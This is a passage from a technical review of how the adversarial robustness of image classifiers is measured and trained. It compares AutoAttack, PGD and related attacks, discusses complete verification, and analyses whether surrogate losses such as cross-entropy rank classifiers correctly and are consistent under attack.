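| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Neither loss is reliable by itself. DLR succeeds against defensive distillation, where the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. Cross-entropy is much stronger against deep neural rejection, which adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. Far from the training images, that network gives all classes nearly equal scores, so DLR's denominator, a difference between scores, becomes almost zero and the loss stops being useful.

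The JPEG defence shows why an attack has to account for the whole defence. It compresses each picture before classifying it, and compression has no useful gradient. Pintor and colleagues also added a layer that makes the gradients misleading. The original attack left out the compression, so its altered pictures often fooled the undefended network but not the defended one. The repaired attack compressed the picture on every forward pass and used an approximate gradient for the compression on the backward pass.

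Attacks on defences that use randomness need a different adaptation. A single gradient depends partly on chance, so Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step when they attacked three such networks. With AutoAttack, they measured robust accuracies 5.9 to 26.5 percentage points below those in the original papers, with the largest drop from 52.8% to 26.3%.

The tests flagged neither of two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network. They did flag the evaluations of six other published defences, because Auto-PGD failed on some pictures even with no limit on how much it could change them. Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. That seems too strong, because an attack without limits can get stuck far outside the allowed set, which is little evidence of what it missed inside.

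Croce and Hein had tested two of the six networks. For one trained with extra unlabelled pictures, accuracy under AutoAttack was only 2.2 points lower than under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. For one trained to maximise the distance to the boundary, it was 8.7 points lower. Yet the unlimited cross-entropy attack failed on four of ten pictures for the first network and two of ten for the second. An alarm is therefore a good reason to try other attacks, but it doesn't measure the overestimate. Pintor and colleagues point out that the absence of an alarm doesn't prove robustness either, because the tests detect only known failures.

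### Vary the classes, starting points and search

In the comparisons above, targeting several wrong classes on CIFAR-10 lowers accuracy more than restarting the same attack, so it is probably the better use of limited computation. Going from one start to five in Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by only 0.2 points, though it lowered that of their digit network by 1.2 points.

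A search without gradients is usually the weaker attack, but it is worth including because it is stronger in some cases, such as k-winners-take-all and the digit networks. On the same CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 53.10% under Square Attack and 44.04% under AutoAttack.

Evaluators should report the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right under every attack. Average loss is a poor substitute because a classifier with lower loss can also have lower accuracy. Suppose a classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.49 on every attacked picture and one wrong class 0.51. Its average cross-entropy loss is 0.71 and its accuracy is zero. If another classifier gives the true class 0.99 on half the pictures and 0.001 on the rest, its average loss is 3.46 but its accuracy is 50%.

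### The same attack in different software

A published attack's strength can vary from one library to another. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, allowing each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Its software wrapped the network, tracked every query and kept the best altered image, even if the attack returned a different one.

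They scored each attack over a range of ε. When robust accuracy is plotted against ε, a stronger attack leaves less area under the curve. For each picture, they took the smallest successful change any attack found as the best known result. An attack's score is the area it removes from the graph, as a share of the area this best result removes. For example, if the whole graph has an area of 9, and the best result leaves 3 while an attack leaves 4, they remove 6 and 5 respectively, so the attack scores 5/6, or 83%.

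No attack reached 100% on average. For L-infinity changes to CIFAR-10 images, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6% and the ordinary version 97.5%. Nearly all the leading attacks normalised the gradient, so a tiny gradient didn't produce a tiny step, and none of the first-place attacks used a fixed step size.

For changes limited by the sum of their absolute values, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and the ART library's version scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to ART's default of five random starts instead of one, which made it run out of queries before it could try smaller changes. More restarts therefore do not always improve an attack when the query budget is fixed.

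On ImageNet under L-infinity limits, the original Auto-PGD scored 39.1% using cross-entropy, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 97% using DLR. The loss alone is unlikely to explain this 58-point difference, because the original code scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, and the two losses usually give similar accuracies on robust ImageNet networks. Running both losses in the same code would show how much of the difference comes from the loss.

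### Ten steps or two hundred

Large comparisons of networks often use short attacks to save computation. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues examined how much this distorts the results. They trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each of 42 pretrained image networks, then attacked them with 10 steps of PGD and again with 200. The longer attack took 41 hours of GPU time, and the shorter one took 2.

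The network ViT-B/16 still correctly classified 60.1% of the pictures it had got right before the attack after 10 steps, but only 8.4% after 200. For DINO ViT-S/16, the share fell by just 2 percentage points between 10 and 200 steps. Across the 42 networks, the share still classified correctly after 10 steps was unrelated to how much it fell afterward (a rank correlation of −0.006, where 1 would be a perfect match in order).

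The short attack nevertheless contains a useful warning. For each picture, Huang and colleagues record four numbers:

- M, the true class's lead over its closest rival before the attack
- L, the largest cut in that lead that the gradient at the original picture predicts
- D₁, the cut that a single step achieves
- D, the cut that the full attack achieves

Dividing by L gives three coordinates that don't depend on the scale of the logits. The slack is M/L, the shortfall is (L − D₁)/L and the drift is (D − D₁)/L. The lead that remains, as a multiple of L, is

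slack + shortfall − 1 − drift

Suppose M is 6, L is 4, D₁ is 3 and ten steps achieve a cut of 5. The slack is 1.5, the shortfall is 0.25 and the drift is 0.5, so the remainder is 0.25 and the true class keeps its lead. If 200 steps achieve a cut of 7, the drift doubles to 1, the remainder falls to −0.25 and the true class loses its lead. Only the drift changes, because the slack and the shortfall don't depend on the number of steps.

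A large drift after 10 steps means that the attack gains a lot by turning away from its initial direction, so further steps may gain more. The median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the robustness lost when the attack ran longer. Seventeen networks lost at least 20 points. If evaluators had picked the 11 networks with the largest drift for further testing, all 11 would have been among these 17, compared with 5 if they had picked 11 by survival rate.

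Some of the collapse may come from how the short attack works. Huang and colleagues keep the one-step point and the last point of each run, so an image could cross the decision boundary midway and still count as correctly classified. Half of the runs also use steps of ε/10, so ten steps can move an image by at most ε. The problem seems concentrated in networks without robust training. Four robust networks lost no accuracy between 10 and 200 steps, though the limit on changes to the images was small.

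### Proving that no misclassified input exists

A failed attack does not prove that every allowed input is classified correctly. Complete verification settles this by determining whether the margin loss is negative throughout the allowed set. *Cascading Robustness Verification* notes that a complete verifier always returns a yes-or-no result, given enough time.

The toy classifier has logits (−x₂, −x₁, x₁), and the input (0, −1) belongs to class 1. Class 3's logit minus class 1's is x₁ + x₂, and class 2's minus class 1's is −x₁ + x₂. With an L-infinity limit of 0.4, x₂ is at most −0.6 and x₁ lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so neither difference can exceed −0.2 and the prediction is correct everywhere in the square. With the earlier limit of 0.8, the maximum difference is 0.6, at the misclassified corner (0.8, −0.2).

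Many neural networks consist of units that pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network isn't linear, but it becomes linear once a verifier fixes which units are on and which are off. If the attacker's changes can switch n units, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. The verifier uses bounds to rule out most of them without checking each one, but there can still be too many left to check. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

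Using an exact solver, Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD overestimated one digit network's robust accuracy by almost 10 points. Croce and Hein's study allows a similar check of AutoAttack, because it includes a digit network that was trained to be easy to verify and has a proven lower bound of 93.32% on its robust accuracy.

| Method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original paper's attack | 96.38% |
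| FAB, targeted | 96.84% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 95.32% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 94.88% |
| Square Attack | 93.97% |
| AutoAttack | 93.96% |
| Verified lower bound | 93.32% |

The true robust accuracy lies between 93.32% and 93.96%. The original attack therefore overestimated robustness by 2.4 to 3.1 percentage points, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy by 1.4 to 2.0, and AutoAttack by at most 0.64. Without Square Attack, the remaining uncertainty would have been more than twice as large.

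A proof of robustness applies only to the calculation it describes. Computers round numbers, so a network's output can depend on the precision and the order of additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) demonstrates this with networks built to behave differently in different computing environments. One classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The leading verifiers tested didn't cover every way such a network might run. In a network not built this way, rounding should matter only for inputs extremely close to the decision boundary.

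### Where standard practice stands

AutoAttack became the standard test through RobustBench, a public benchmark that runs it on submitted networks and ranks them by robust accuracy. RobustBench later added a warning for results in which Square Attack beats the gradient attacks. On Croce and Hein's 49 networks, this warning would flag k-winners-take-all but also eight of the nine digit networks, including several whose accuracy AutoAttack lowered by less than 3 points. The warning would miss every other CIFAR-10 defence that lost more than 10 points, because AutoAttack's gradient attacks had already exposed them.

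For the leading networks, stronger attacks barely lower the robust accuracy that AutoAttack reports. Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks against the top ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The combination lowered AutoAttack's figure by less than 0.2 points on nine of them. The tenth fell from 68.06% to 67.07%, enough to move it from third place to fifth. A combination of just two attacks, their own and a targeted Auto-PGD, gave lower figures than AutoAttack on all 29 networks they tested across three datasets. The difference was at most 0.15 points, and the combination took a quarter of the time.

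Even large studies don't always rely on AutoAttack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes it as widely adopted but uses FGSM and PGD for its main comparison of image classifiers, because AutoAttack reduced nearly all the networks without robust training to below 10% accuracy. Choosing a smaller ε or measuring the distance to the decision boundary would be a better way to tell such networks apart. A weaker attack also spreads the scores out, but some of the spread reflects how hard each network is to attack with that method rather than how robust it is.

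Other researchers use PGD for the main experiments and stronger tests as a check. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) compares small and large networks under PGD, repeats the comparison with AutoAttack, and runs the six tests by Pintor and colleagues. The trends were the same under both attacks, and none of the six tests indicated a problem.

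## Does the worst-case loss rank and train classifiers correctly?

A picture's worst-case loss is the highest loss anywhere in its allowed set. Researchers can average it over many pictures to compare classifiers, and they use adversarial training to try to lower that average. In both cases the average is a proxy for the robust error, which is the share of pictures whose allowed set contains a misclassified input (100% minus the robust accuracy).

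### Ranking two classifiers

A construction in a proof by Le and colleagues can be turned into a small two-class example. Each input is a single number, and the attacker can move it by up to 1. All 100 test inputs have true class 1. Ninety-nine are at 0 and one is at 3.

Classifier A gives class 1 a lead of 10 everywhere except between 0.9 and 1.1, where class 2 leads by 0.004. Classifier B gives class 1 a lead of 0.004 everywhere. Both classify every unaltered input correctly. An attacker can move the 99 inputs at 0 to 1, where A misclassifies them, but can't move the input at 3 into the range where A is wrong. B classifies all 100 inputs correctly even after the attack.

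| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 1% | 100% |
| Average worst-case cross-entropy | 0.688 | 0.691 |
| Average worst-case margin loss | −0.096 | −0.004 |

A has the lower average on both losses, so both rank it ahead. A narrow error has a cross-entropy loss of 0.695 and a narrow success has a loss of 0.691. These are so close that the one input A classifies correctly with great confidence is enough to give A the lower average cross-entropy. The margin loss has the same problem. Its sign shows whether each input is classified correctly, but its average also depends on the size of each loss.

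Le and colleagues prove that, for any positive limit on the attacker, there are data and two classifiers for which the classifier with the lower worst-case loss has a robust error as close to 100% as you like, while the other has a robust error of zero. Their theorem covers cross-entropy, the margin loss, the difference of logits ratio and the hinge loss, among others.

A second theorem identifies the losses that always rank classifiers by robust error. The argument rules out everything else in stages:

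- All correct outputs must have the same loss. Otherwise a classifier can make up for some errors with extra confidence elsewhere, as A does.
- All wrong outputs must have the same loss. Otherwise many mild errors can cost less than a few severe ones.
- The gap between the two values must be the same for every true class. Otherwise errors on one class count for more than errors on another.

The worst-case loss ranks every pair of classifiers correctly only if the loss is the classification error multiplied by a positive constant, plus an offset that may depend on the true class. The offset doesn't affect the ranking because an attack doesn't change the true class. But this loss has no useful gradient, so no loss that is practical for gradient training can rank every pair correctly.

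Ranking every pair of classifiers correctly is a demanding standard, because the theorem allows any data and practically any function from inputs to scores. The theorem doesn't establish how often the loss ranks two trained networks incorrectly. Le and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight other networks and point to one that had both higher robust accuracy and higher loss than the ResNet-18 on the full test set. The single photographs on which loss and correctness disagreed for all eight pairs are weaker evidence, because Le and colleagues picked them for that disagreement.

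Even the full-test-set result is weak evidence about the true worst-case loss. It uses the highest loss among the points found by the search-and-bisect method, which looks for errors close to the original picture. Losses may be much higher deeper inside the misclassified region, and including them could change how the two networks rank.

### Does adversarial training lose its guarantee?

Robey and colleagues argue that using a surrogate loss in adversarial training "voids all guarantees" about robustness. An attack that maximises cross-entropy can return a correctly classified input, so they conclude that training on such inputs might not make the classifier more robust.

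This goes too far. The ln 2 bound on the ordinary error rate carries over to attacks. If an allowed set contains a misclassified input, the highest loss in the set is at least ln 2, even if it occurs at a correctly classified point. Averaging over pictures gives

robust error ≤ average worst-case cross-entropy loss / ln 2

This holds for every classifier. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) proves the two-class version for a broad family of losses.

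Training on a failed attack can also work in practice. In the toy three-class classifier with an allowed disc of radius 0.8, cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where the prediction is right. Add a number b to the logit of class 1, start it at zero, and let training adjust only b. At (0, −0.2) the slope of the loss with respect to b is −0.621, so one training step with a learning rate of 0.5 raises b to 0.31. The disc contains misclassified points only while b is below 0.131, so that one step removes them all. (In real training, pictures of the other classes would push b back down.)

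After that step the worst-case loss is 0.79, still too high to prove that the disc is free of errors. The proof requires a loss below 0.693, which requires a b of 0.493. So the classifier becomes robust well before we can use the bound to prove it.

The bound's looseness is a problem for training. Going from classifier B to classifier A lowers the average worst-case loss from 0.691 to 0.688 but raises the robust error from 0% to 99%. The bound allows this because it only limits the robust error to at most 99.7% for B and 99.3% for A. A very low worst-case loss guarantees robustness, but reducing the loss from one high value to another doesn't guarantee a lower robust error.

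The other problem is that training replaces the true worst-case loss with the loss at whatever point the attack found, which may be far lower. In Robey and colleagues' results, a network trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 94.22% of FGSM-altered test pictures but only 75.43% of unaltered ones. Its accuracy was 1.49% under ten-step PGD and zero under Auto-PGD. The guarantee failed here because a one-step search missed the high losses, so the result is little evidence about whether cross-entropy was the right thing to maximise.

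### Giving the attacker a different objective

Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker and the network should optimise different functions, which they call a non-zero-sum game. Their method alters each training picture with the BETA attack to raise the margin loss, then updates the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss on the altered picture.

If the attack finds the true maximum of the margin loss, the cross-entropy at that point, divided by ln 2, is also an upper bound on the error. This bound is never looser than the usual one, since the loss at one point can't exceed the highest loss in the set. In the toy disc, the cross-entropy is 0.920 at that point and 0.970 at its highest. So the proposal tightens a guarantee that standard adversarial training already had in principle, but the tighter guarantee depends just as much on an exact search.

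The networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The table compares the best checkpoint, chosen using held-out images during training, with the last one. The final column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks. MART is a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently.

| Training | Unaltered, best | Auto-PGD, best | Auto-PGD, last | Any of five attacks, last |
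|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 44.36% | 42.62% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 41.33% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 45.00% | 42.90% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% | 45.25% |

With ten steps, the BETA-trained network was no more robust than the PGD-trained network at the best checkpoint, though it was 1.7 points more accurate on unaltered pictures. At the last checkpoint, it was 1.5 points more accurate under Auto-PGD. That probably understates the difference, because the PGD-trained network's accuracy was 42.62% under Auto-PGD but only 39.45% under plain 40-step PGD, and its true robust accuracy can't be higher than the lower figure. Using the lowest accuracy measured for each network, BETA's lead at the last checkpoint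 is almost 5 points.

BETA's lead requires more computation. With ten classes, ten BETA steps take 90 gradient computations per picture, compared with ten for PGD. The five-step version still takes 45 and was less robust than PGD training at the best checkpoint. A fairer test would give PGD training the same number of gradient computations, using the extra ones for restarts or for targeting each wrong class with cross-entropy.

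### Is the surrogate to blame for robust overfitting?

The difference at the last checkpoint comes from robust overfitting. In standard adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images typically peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls as training continues. For the PGD-trained network, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 46.74% at the best checkpoint to 39.90% at the last. With ten-step BETA training, it fell from 45.67% to 45.39%, and with twenty-step BETA training, from 49.96% to 48.67%.

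Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is caused by using the wrong surrogate. Their experiment shows that their method greatly reduces it, but their explanation is less certain. A misaligned attack should make a network less robust on both training and test pictures, which doesn't obviously explain why robustness on test pictures rises and then falls. BETA training also differs from PGD training in its optimiser and in how much it searches, and either difference could contribute to the reduction.

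A two-class problem would distinguish between these explanations. With two classes, cross-entropy and the margin loss are highest at the same input, so BETA training and standard adversarial training are the same method if the search is exact. If robust overfitting still appears, misalignment between the two losses can't be its only cause.

### Calibration and consistency

Theorists also study what a loss guarantees in the limit, rather than at a given value. They call a loss consistent if, whatever the data, the error approaches its lowest possible value as the average loss approaches the lowest value any classifier could reach.

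Calibration is the same requirement applied to one input at a time. The label at that input is random, like the flip of a biased coin. A loss is calibrated if a score with nearly the lowest expected loss always has nearly the lowest expected error too. In ordinary two-class problems, the two properties are equivalent if the classifier can be any measurable function, which covers practically any rule, because such a classifier can choose its score at each input separately. Cross-entropy has both properties.

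Attacks remove that freedom, because the score at one input affects the worst-case loss of all its neighbours. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a simple example of what can go wrong, adapted from Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022). The two labels are equally likely at every point of a ball, and the attacker can move any point of the ball to any other. The classifier predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise.

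| Classifier | Worst-case cross-entropy | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0 everywhere | 0.693 | 50% |
| Score 0.1 at the centre, −0.1 elsewhere | 0.744 | 100% |
| Score 0.01 at the centre, −0.01 elsewhere | 0.698 | 100% |

The first classifier has the lowest possible loss and robust error here. The other two always fail because the attacker can move a +1 input away from the centre and a −1 input onto it. As the scores shrink towards zero, the loss approaches its minimum while the robust error stays at 100%, so cross-entropy is not consistent under attack.

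This failure occurs with only one wrong class, so it can't be caused by probability spread over several wrong classes. It also affects BETA training, which is equivalent to standard adversarial training here. Having the attacker maximise the margin loss doesn't restore consistency if the network is still trained to minimise cross-entropy.

### Which losses pass the test?

Frank and Niles-Weed prove an exact condition for two classes and all measurable functions. Write φ(a) for the loss when the true class leads by a. The worst-case version of φ is consistent if and only if some value of a makes

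½φ(a) + ½φ(−a) < φ(0)

When both labels are equally likely, a nonzero score must have a lower average loss than a score of zero. No convex loss φ can satisfy this, because the average of a convex function at a and −a is never below its value at 0. For cross-entropy at a = 1, the average is 0.813 and φ(0) is 0.693.

The ρ-margin loss satisfies this condition. It is 1 when the prediction is wrong, falls in a straight line as the lead grows, and reaches 0 at a lead of ρ. Its value at zero is 1, while a definite guess has an average loss of ½. In the ball example, the tiny scores now have a worst-case loss close to 1, and a score of −ρ everywhere has an average worst-case loss of ½, so minimising the loss steers training away from the bad classifiers. However, the loss is flat wherever the prediction is wrong, so its gradient can't help a network correct a clear mistake.

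Earlier results covered different sets of classifiers. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) studied linear models and concluded that no convex loss is calibrated under attack, though some non-convex ones are. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues corrected and extended this work in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*. All the results below are for two-class problems.

| Work | Classifiers covered | Main result |
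|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Linear models | Convex losses are not calibrated |
| Awasthi and colleagues | Linear models, neural networks, all measurable functions | Convex losses are not calibrated, even in worst-case form, and calibrated losses need not be consistent |
| Meunier and colleagues | All measurable functions | Convex losses are not consistent |
| Frank and Niles-Weed | All measurable functions | The exact condition for consistency |

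Awasthi and colleagues repair the negative result about convex losses for linear models and extend it to neural networks, so Robey and colleagues' statement that they "challenge" it is misleading. Awasthi and colleagues do reject the inference from calibration to consistency, and they show that losses Bao and colleagues proposed are calibrated but not consistent.

There is also a conflict over which losses are consistent. The abstract by Awasthi and colleagues states that no continuous surrogate is consistent without assumptions about the data. Taken literally, this contradicts the theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed, since the ρ-margin loss is continuous and its worst-case version is consistent for all data. The introduction to the earlier paper makes a narrower claim, that many calibrated losses are not consistent, and gives positive results for the worst-case ρ-margin loss under some conditions.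 The sweeping sentence is probably meant for a narrower set of losses or classifiers. (Natalie Frank is an author of both papers.)

Awasthi and colleagues suggest that inconsistent losses could be why adversarially trained networks perform poorly. This is speculative, because the proofs concern what an ideal learner might do on awkward data, not what gradient descent does on photographs.

### How much error can a small excess loss hide?

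In the ball example, both labels are equally likely for every input, which is unusual. Frank reports that if the data distribution has a density, a convex loss that is consistent in ordinary classification stays consistent under attack exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. Equivalently, some optimal attack must leave almost no inputs for which both labels are equally likely.

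Her 2025 bounds turn this into numbers. They limit the excess robust error, meaning the amount above the lowest achievable, to a multiple of the excess worst-case loss. The multiple depends on how clear the labels remain after an optimal attack. For cross-entropy, her formula gives these values:

| Probability of the likelier label is always at least | Multiple |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5.3 |
| 75% | 20 |
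| 55% | 523 |

At 75%, an excess loss of 0.01 still allows 20 percentage points of excess robust error. For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed prove, with no assumption about the data, that the excess robust error is at most the excess loss. Frank notes that her constants may not be the best possible.

A more general bound covers data with no such minimum, if the best robust classifier is essentially unique. Frank illustrates it with two bell curves of equal width, one per class. An optimal attack shifts each curve towards the other by ε. As ε approaches half the distance between their centres, the shifted curves merge, more inputs become almost equally likely to belong to either class, and the bound weakens until it fails.

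At the other extreme, the classes lie more than 2ε apart, and a classifier can have a robust error of zero. The lowest achievable worst-case loss is then also zero, and the multiple for cross-entropy is 1/ln 2, or 1.44, the same as in the direct bound. Image benchmarks are meant to be close to this case, since evaluators choose an ε small enough that people can still recognise the altered images. If they are, the inconsistency of cross-entropy matters less for image classifiers than the high losses that trained networks still have and the failure of attacks to find the maximum loss.
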